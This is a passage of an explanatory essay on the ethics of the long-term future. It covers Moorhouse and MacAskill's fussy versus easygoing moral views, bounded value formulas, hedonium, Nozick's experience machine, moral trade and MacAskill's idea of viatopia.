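In the rest of the argument, which does not rely on multiplying factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures come close in value to the best, and fussy if only a narrow range do. To decide which it is, they ask how likely a mostly-great future would be if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. If that probability is very low, say under 1%, the view is fussy.

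On a linear view, the greatest value people can achieve grows in proportion to their resources. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, since twice as many galaxies can hold roughly twice as many happy lives. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future. A common-sense utopia, if limited to our solar system, would achieve far less.

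A future's value depends on both how many resources a civilization uses and how well it uses them. Suppose a civilization used 80% of the resources it could reach and got 60% as much value from each unit as the best use would give. It would achieve about 48% of the possible value, just short of a mostly great future.

Reaching even 60% of the value of the best possible future may be very hard. On a linear view, each region of space adds its own value regardless of what happens elsewhere, so there is a best way to use a given quantity of matter and energy, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That best use might be a whole planet with a long history, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses of resources are far better than nearly all the others. They compare this to wealth, city sizes and scientific citations,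 where a few cases are far larger than the rest. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Wealth and citations build on themselves in ways that happiness may not, and an experience can be twice as intense without being twice as good. But the conclusion doesn't depend on extreme differences. There are astronomically many things people could do with a galaxy, and most of them would create very little that anyone values. If people chose without looking for the best use, it would be surprising if they achieved even half its value. Linear views do seem fussy, and common-sense utopia scores almost nothing on them.

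They also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find this conclusion unacceptable.

### If value has a ceiling

One way to avoid that conclusion is to say that value is bounded, so no world can be better than some maximum. A simple formula with this property is v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), where x is the amount of good minus the amount of bad. One unit of good is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.67, and ten 0.91, but no amount reaches 1.

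If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilizations, then humanity can add only a little to an enormous total. For practical purposes, the view is then as linear and as fussy as one with no ceiling. Suppose the universe already holds 1,000 units of good. Under the formula, a second unit from humanity would add 99.8% as much value as the first. In an otherwise empty universe, it would add only a third as much.

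An easygoing view therefore needs a ceiling on the difference humanity makes, low enough that a modest civilization could get near it. Even then, a lot depends on how goods and bads combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a world that has ten units of good and one of bad with a world that has five units of good and no bad. With the formula above, there are two ways to score them:

- **Separately.** Apply the formula to the goods and to the bads, then add the results. The mixed world scores 0.91 minus 0.50, or 0.41, while the world with no bads scores 0.83.
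- **Jointly.** Subtract the bads from the goods, then apply the formula once. The mixed world has nine units left and scores 0.90, so it beats the world with no bads, which still scores 0.83.

Separate scoring makes the value of a large civilization extremely sensitive to small evils. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star scores 0.5, and an equal amount of bad scores minus 0.5. Now suppose a civilization fills all 10²² stars within reach, and one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. Its goods score almost exactly 1, but its bads add up to one star system's worth and score minus 0.5, so its total is about 0.5. One more star system's worth of bads would bring the total well below that. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate scoring is fussy as well, since almost no civilization will contain so little that is bad.

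But this objection to the easygoing liberal is less direct than it seems, because separate scoring can be fussy about futures in general and still place a common-sense utopia well above extinction, as long as that utopia stays small. Suppose one part in a thousand of what a society creates is bad. A common-sense utopia around a single star would still score just under 0.5, because its bads are tiny in absolute terms. A civilization with the same proportion of bads across 10²² stars would score about 0, no better than extinction.

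Joint scoring with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution is the one clearly easygoing view they find, and they have several objections to it:

- A tiny change can transform the score. If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel a much larger region of goods, the total is zero, and adding one common-sense utopia around one star makes the whole future mostly great.
- A ceiling on the difference humanity makes can lead to strange rankings. One option may give the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value as another option, and a better chance of reaching some, yet still rank lower.
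- If there is no limit on how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and extinction may look preferable. If there is a limit, then in a world already close to it, a 50–50 gamble between vastly more suffering and enough good to cancel the existing suffering can come out as an improvement.

These are real problems, but the fussy views have comparable ones. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed paradise, and on a view with separate scoring, a few bad star systems among 10²² can ruin the whole future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also stress that the easygoing view is only a small share of the possible views, but this is weak evidence against it, since the correct view might be in that share. They have shown that the easygoing view is harder to defend than it first seems, but not that it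 is wrong.

### When people are unsure which view is right

Averaging across views seems a natural response to this uncertainty. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three views, one linear and two bounded. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each bounded view, so its average value is 0.53, which comes close to supporting the easygoing liberal's position.

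They object that this average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, though nothing requires that. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this made the best feasible future vastly better. If the gap must stay at 1, anything of a known size is now worth less than a billionth of what it was before on that view, and the view stops affecting ordinary decisions. The size of the universe would be an absurd reason for a view to lose its influence.

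They prefer two other methods. One adjusts the views so that the value of possible futures varies by the same amount on each. The other compares the views two at a time to find outcomes on which they agree. Both methods give the linear view more influence over choices between futures better than extinction, which makes the combined view fussier.

These methods can rank the same options differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, with a bolder one that has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. Equalising the variation slightly favours the safe option, while the pairwise comparison strongly favours the bold one. If reasonable methods give different results for such an important choice, a precise score for common-sense utopia deserves little trust.

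### Futures worse than extinction, and futures nobody can rank

The product model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a negative product. A civilization that spread suffering across the galaxy would still get a small positive score. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because a society that was monstrous in two ways would have two negative factors, which multiply to a positive score. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, a reader objected that the series assumes the future will be good by default. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill don't think bad futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring, and that they left them out to keep the argument focused.

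Including bad futures would not make mostly-great futures easier to reach, so the main conclusion still holds. But it would weaken the case for helping humanity survive. If the average future in which humanity survives were worse than extinction, helping humanity survive without improving its prospects would do harm on average.

Another difficulty is that the framework requires a complete ranking, in which any two futures are either equally good or one is better. Someone might compare a quiet world of monks and scholars with a loud one full of festivals and rivalry, and think neither is better. She might also deny that they are equally good, because adding one more pleasant afternoon to the quiet world would not make it better than the loud one. For her, there may be no gamble exactly as good as common-sense utopia. She might prefer the utopia to a 20% chance of the best future and prefer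 a 95% chance to the utopia, but have no view about some of the chances in between. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness "a very substantive assumption" and leave the matter to later work. If many comparisons are like this, it may be impossible to say whether common-sense utopia is mostly great, and neither side of the debate would be right.

### A small fraction of something enormous

Scoring futures as fractions of the best possible one can also make a wonderful world sound bleak, which Moorhouse calls a "missing mood" in the same thread. He says the joy, freedom and discovery in common-sense utopia would be entirely real, and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far, even if its value were a tiny fraction of the best possible. So the easygoing liberal can accept a very low score and still be right that common-sense utopia would be a marvellous place to live.

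She may also not care about the rest of the universe. Moorhouse lists several relaxed attitudes that he thinks are "not totally doomed". One person might only need her own part of the future to go as she wishes and the rest to avoid anything morally repugnant. Another might have wishes that are easy for others to grant, so that trade could satisfy them. Others might trust society to work out what is valuable and then pursue it, though they could still accept that the target is narrow.

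The low scores also don't imply that only a near-best future is worth pursuing. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) challenges the assumption that most futures are either near-worthless or near-best. If many futures fall between those extremes, moving from a middling future to a better one can matter a great deal.

A reader named Rafael asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss, when they could steadily improve the world they have. Moorhouse replied that making great futures more likely is a useful rule of thumb and doesn't require betting everything on the best one. He sympathised with the worry about strategies such as centralising power and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. He hopes that aiming high and improving things step by step will mostly lead to the same actions, such as preventing concentrations of power.

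Rafael pointed to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome. A permanent ban on leaving the solar system could be an example. It might make common-sense utopia safer, and the easygoing liberal could happily accept it, but on a linear view it would give up nearly all the value the future could have.

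## Would a future of pure or simulated bliss count as a success?

A civilization that settled other galaxies would still have to decide what kinds of lives to fill them with. The simplest answer is to make everyone feel as good as possible all the time. Karnofsky puts this at the radical end of his range of utopias and suggests several versions. People might lie in a stupor of simple pleasure, live in enlightened calm, or relive one lovely moment again and again, with their memory of it erased each time so they don't get bored. He expects many readers to dislike all of these, and some to call them dystopias.

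The virtual worlds he likes better contain much misery. In the fifty-year "song", the marriage falls apart slowly and painfully, and the listener has to live through that before the music in the bar can have its effect. A hedonist could approve of the divorce only if it led to more pleasure than it took away, and would ask why the computer couldn't supply the pleasure directly.

The song also requires a simulated spouse. If the spouse is conscious, the artist has created a person just so the listener can experience a break-up, but if not, the listener spends 25 years married to something that isn't conscious. Karnofsky doesn't discuss this. The song is probably easier to accept because the listener comes out of it and can argue about it with other people who have heard it.

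### A waiting room with four doors

In Karnofsky's favourite utopia, everyone starts in a waiting room and picks one of four doors. The second door leads to constant pleasure, and the others lead to milder utopias from his range. Anyone may also design and add another world. People live long enough to spend about two ordinary lifetimes behind each door.

They also choose how they can later reconsider their choice. One person might always remember the room and return by silently reciting a pass code. Another might forget it, then find herself back there after ten years, free to resume her life or try another door. People who remember the room can't reliably convince those who have forgotten it that it exists.

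Forgetting the exit until a fixed date is a bit like having a general anaesthetic. The patient can't change her mind while she is under, but she agreed beforehand and someone will wake her. A decade of bliss with no memory of the exit seems acceptable on the same terms. But Karnofsky gives the ten years only as an example, and if the rules let someone pick a date beyond the end of her life, a single decision would bind her for centuries.

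The return visit may not be a fair test either. After ten years of constant pleasure, an ordinary waiting room would feel awful, and she might go back through the second door just to end that feeling, as a smoker lights up to end a craving. Requiring her to spend a year behind another door first would help. Children are a harder problem, because although Karnofsky says every citizen starts in the waiting room, people behind some of the doors raise families, and parents who had forgotten the room couldn't tell a child that it existed.

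Choice answers only some of the objections to bliss, even with better rules. It prevents coercion, so people who hate the idea need not live that way. But someone with an objective list view could respect a woman's decision to go through the second door and still think she was wasting her life there.

### Happiness machines and satisfied customers

Choice helps less when a civilization designs new beings from scratch, because nobody can ask them beforehand what they want to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill use their happiness machines, blissful beings without autonomy or growth, to show how much could go wrong. On an objective list view, a future full of them would lack almost everything of value. If hedonism is true, filling the future with striving, art and friendship instead might be "a tremendous waste of resources".

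Suppose the computing power that runs one happy and accomplished person could instead run a thousand machines, each as happy as she is. A hedonist who adds up happiness would then think a future of accomplished people was a thousandth as good as a future of these machines.

The theories rarely conflict this sharply today. Money, education and health help people under any of them, and most goods on the objective list, such as friendship, also feel good. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a theory of wellbeing becomes popular by fitting people's intuitions about familiar cases, and those intuitions are fairly uniform. They compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points and then go off in different directions.

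Once everybody is rich and healthy, the improvements that every theory of wellbeing favours start to run out. A civilization that can design minds moves far beyond these familiar improvements. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a life increasingly optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences to satisfy.

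Someone unsure which theory is right could be badly wrong in either direction, but wrongly choosing a varied world is easier to undo. Its citizens could still build happiness machines if they became convinced hedonists, whereas the machines could hardly switch to a life that includes friendship, because they would lack autonomy. This is a reason to start with the varied world, even for someone who thinks hedonism is probably true, as long as the delay doesn't sacrifice too much value.

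The residents' satisfaction would not settle whether such a future was a success. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer their preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". Similarly, if a landlord gave his tenants a pill that made them love damp, they would be delighted with their flats however wet the walls were, so nobody could judge the condition of the flats by asking whether the tenants liked them.

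Upbringing also shapes preferences, but children who grow up in misery usually notice it. A designer could remove that check, for example by creating digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain.

The pill is especially awkward for the preference-satisfaction view, because the tenants get what they want. Defenders can say that only preferences formed in the right way count, but then they have to explain what the right way is. A hedonist would count the tenants' pleasure in full but wouldn't have to call the building a success, since the tenants might have felt far more pleasure somewhere else.

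### Hedonium

The purest version of the hedonist's ideal might contain nothing we would recognise as a person. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium", which the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry defines as the universe's resources arranged to produce pleasurable experience as efficiently as possible. Its designers would leave out memory, friendship and even a sense of self if these used energy that could produce more pleasure elsewhere. The idea assumes that such matter would feel something, a much bolder assumption than Karnofsky's about faithful copies of human brains.

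Shulman also named the opposite, "dolorium", matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. He argued that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. Simon Knutsson objects that this ignores the cost of making the hardware, and that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to create.

Another complaint about hedonium is that it would be the same everywhere. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill points out that almost all existing theories of how to value populations favour this sameness. He asks whether someone with an extraordinarily long life would choose to relive the best experience forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He thinks most people would prefer many different wonderful experiences, and that if variety matters within a life, it probably matters across lives too.

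Under his alternative, each near-copy of an experience eventually adds less value than the one before. As a crude illustration, suppose *n* copies of a joy are worth n/(1 + n). A thousand copies of one joy would then be worth just under 1, while a thousand completely different joys, each worth 1/2, would be worth 500. In MacAskill's version, the added value falls much more gradually, and only once there are a great many copies.

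According to the blog post *The Reified Referent*, Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from this variety, and MacAskill answered that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about individuals' experiences. Thornley's objection has force, since a blissful being feels no worse when a trillion others feel the same thing. MacAskill can reply that a world still loses something if a wonderful kind of moment never happens because a very slightly better one always takes its place.

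But this objection applies more to copying than to bliss. A universe of countless different blissful experiences, few of them involving knowledge or achievement, could still be very good on MacAskill's view, which by default counts experiences rather than whole lives.

Even if hedonism is true, people pursuing their own interests might never create hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill say people might, "perhaps reasonably", prefer not to turn themselves into machines for generating pleasure. The best experiences may also be so alien that no human could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. And people acting only out of self-interest would have no reason to create happy strangers.

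In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Someone could share this worry and still think hedonium would be valuable, because a good outcome doesn't justify every way of reaching it. MacAskill says his series doesn't claim people should always maximise the good regardless of the means.

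### Nozick's machine

All these arguments are about whether pleasure is enough. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also tests whether it matters that a life is real. In the thought experiment, scientists stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library, comes out after two years to pick more, and believes while inside that everything is really happening. Nozick expects people to refuse to plug in. He thinks they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have those experiences, and that they want contact with a reality that humans did not make.

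People might also refuse because they don't want to give up the life they know. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard turned the choice around in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine, and that they could either leave or stay and forget the conversation. He gave different groups different accounts of their real lives:

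| Real life outside the machine | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Unlike the life they knew, with no details | 46% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality above everything else, far fewer would have stayed. A glamorous real life also didn't draw out more people than an unknown one, though the groups were small. Attachment to the familiar seems to partly explain these choices. But 54% of the second group gave up everything familiar for a life they knew almost nothing about except that it was real. Some may have hoped it would be better, but reality probably mattered to many of them.

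Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), tried to remove the attachment altogether. When he gave people a version of Nozick's original choice, 84% refused the machine. He asked others what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half more. Of these, 55% chose the machine. Part of the difference may come from deciding for someone else, since people often recommend comfort to others that they would turn down themselves.

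These experiments weaken Nozick's argument, which relied on refusal being the obvious response and on people refusing for the reasons he gave, though the experiments can't show what makes a life good.

Nozick's machine also combines false beliefs, a lack of real company and artificial surroundings. Alice, on Karnofsky's simulated mountainside, has only the artificial surroundings, so someone could refuse the machine and happily move to the mountainside. A virtual world would be much closer to the machine if its only resident believed that its unconscious characters were her friends.

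### Trading with people who want something else

More thought may not bring everyone to the same view of bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people walking from the same spot, who will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who continue to disagree.

The easiest trades are between people who want different things. People content with a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get a future very close to the best they could imagine.

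A hedonist and someone who mainly values wisdom are harder to satisfy together if each wants as much as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the two could agree to create beings that are both very blissful and very wise. Splitting the resources equally would give each person half of what the whole could provide, so the shared beings are better for both only if they achieve more than half the possible bliss and more than half the possible wisdom from the same resources. That could work if making blissful minds wise takes little extra hardware, but not if the most efficient way to produce bliss leaves no room for thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people who always want more would gain much from such bargains, because the best use of resources on each person's view is probably very specific.

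Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a bargain with much larger gains. A million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, perhaps hedonium or civilizations of flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of the shared good at 1, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, each person simulates themselves. If they all switch to the shared good, each gives up 1,000 and gains a million.

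Each person would do slightly better if everyone else switched and she didn't, so the bargain may need a government that can tax people. The bargain also needs a good that they all value at least a little. Hedonium would qualify only if people with other theories of wellbeing thought it had some value.

Threats could ruin these bargains. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. A hedonist would be vulnerable to a threat to make dolorium. If Shulman is right about efficiency, a galaxy of dolorium could cancel out the value of a galaxy of hedonium, and if Knutsson is right, it might also take fewer resources to build. On views that give suffering extra weight, threats carried out with a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the future's value.

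People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill want society to try hard to prevent threats, even at some sacrifice, but they aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that could prevent them, or that such a system would last.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society should not try to choose its final destination yet. Viatopia is his name for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to see where they are. Viatopia might include material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to gain from trade. People would also keep many futures open, reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time.

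MacAskill contrasts this with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". He likes much about that approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects them to during the development of superintelligent AI.

In a 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was a slightly vacuous idea. MacAskill conceded that it was "not the most substantive thing" and said he meant it as a framework for organising thought. The idea has some content, since it rules out committing to a blueprint now, but its features can conflict. A society that keeps every future open must let people change its institutions, but MacAskill also wants those institutions to be hard to overturn. He planned further essays on what viatopia would look like, but no essay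 listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page up to April 2026 has "viatopia" in its title.

MacAskill does not apply the idea to Karnofsky's waiting room, but the idea seems to support letting people try constant pleasure if they can come back, and waiting before turning whole galaxies into hedonium. A convinced hedonist would lose only a tiny part of the possible bliss by waiting a few centuries while people argued, because galaxies last for billions of years. This assumes that nobody would use the time to lock in something worse.
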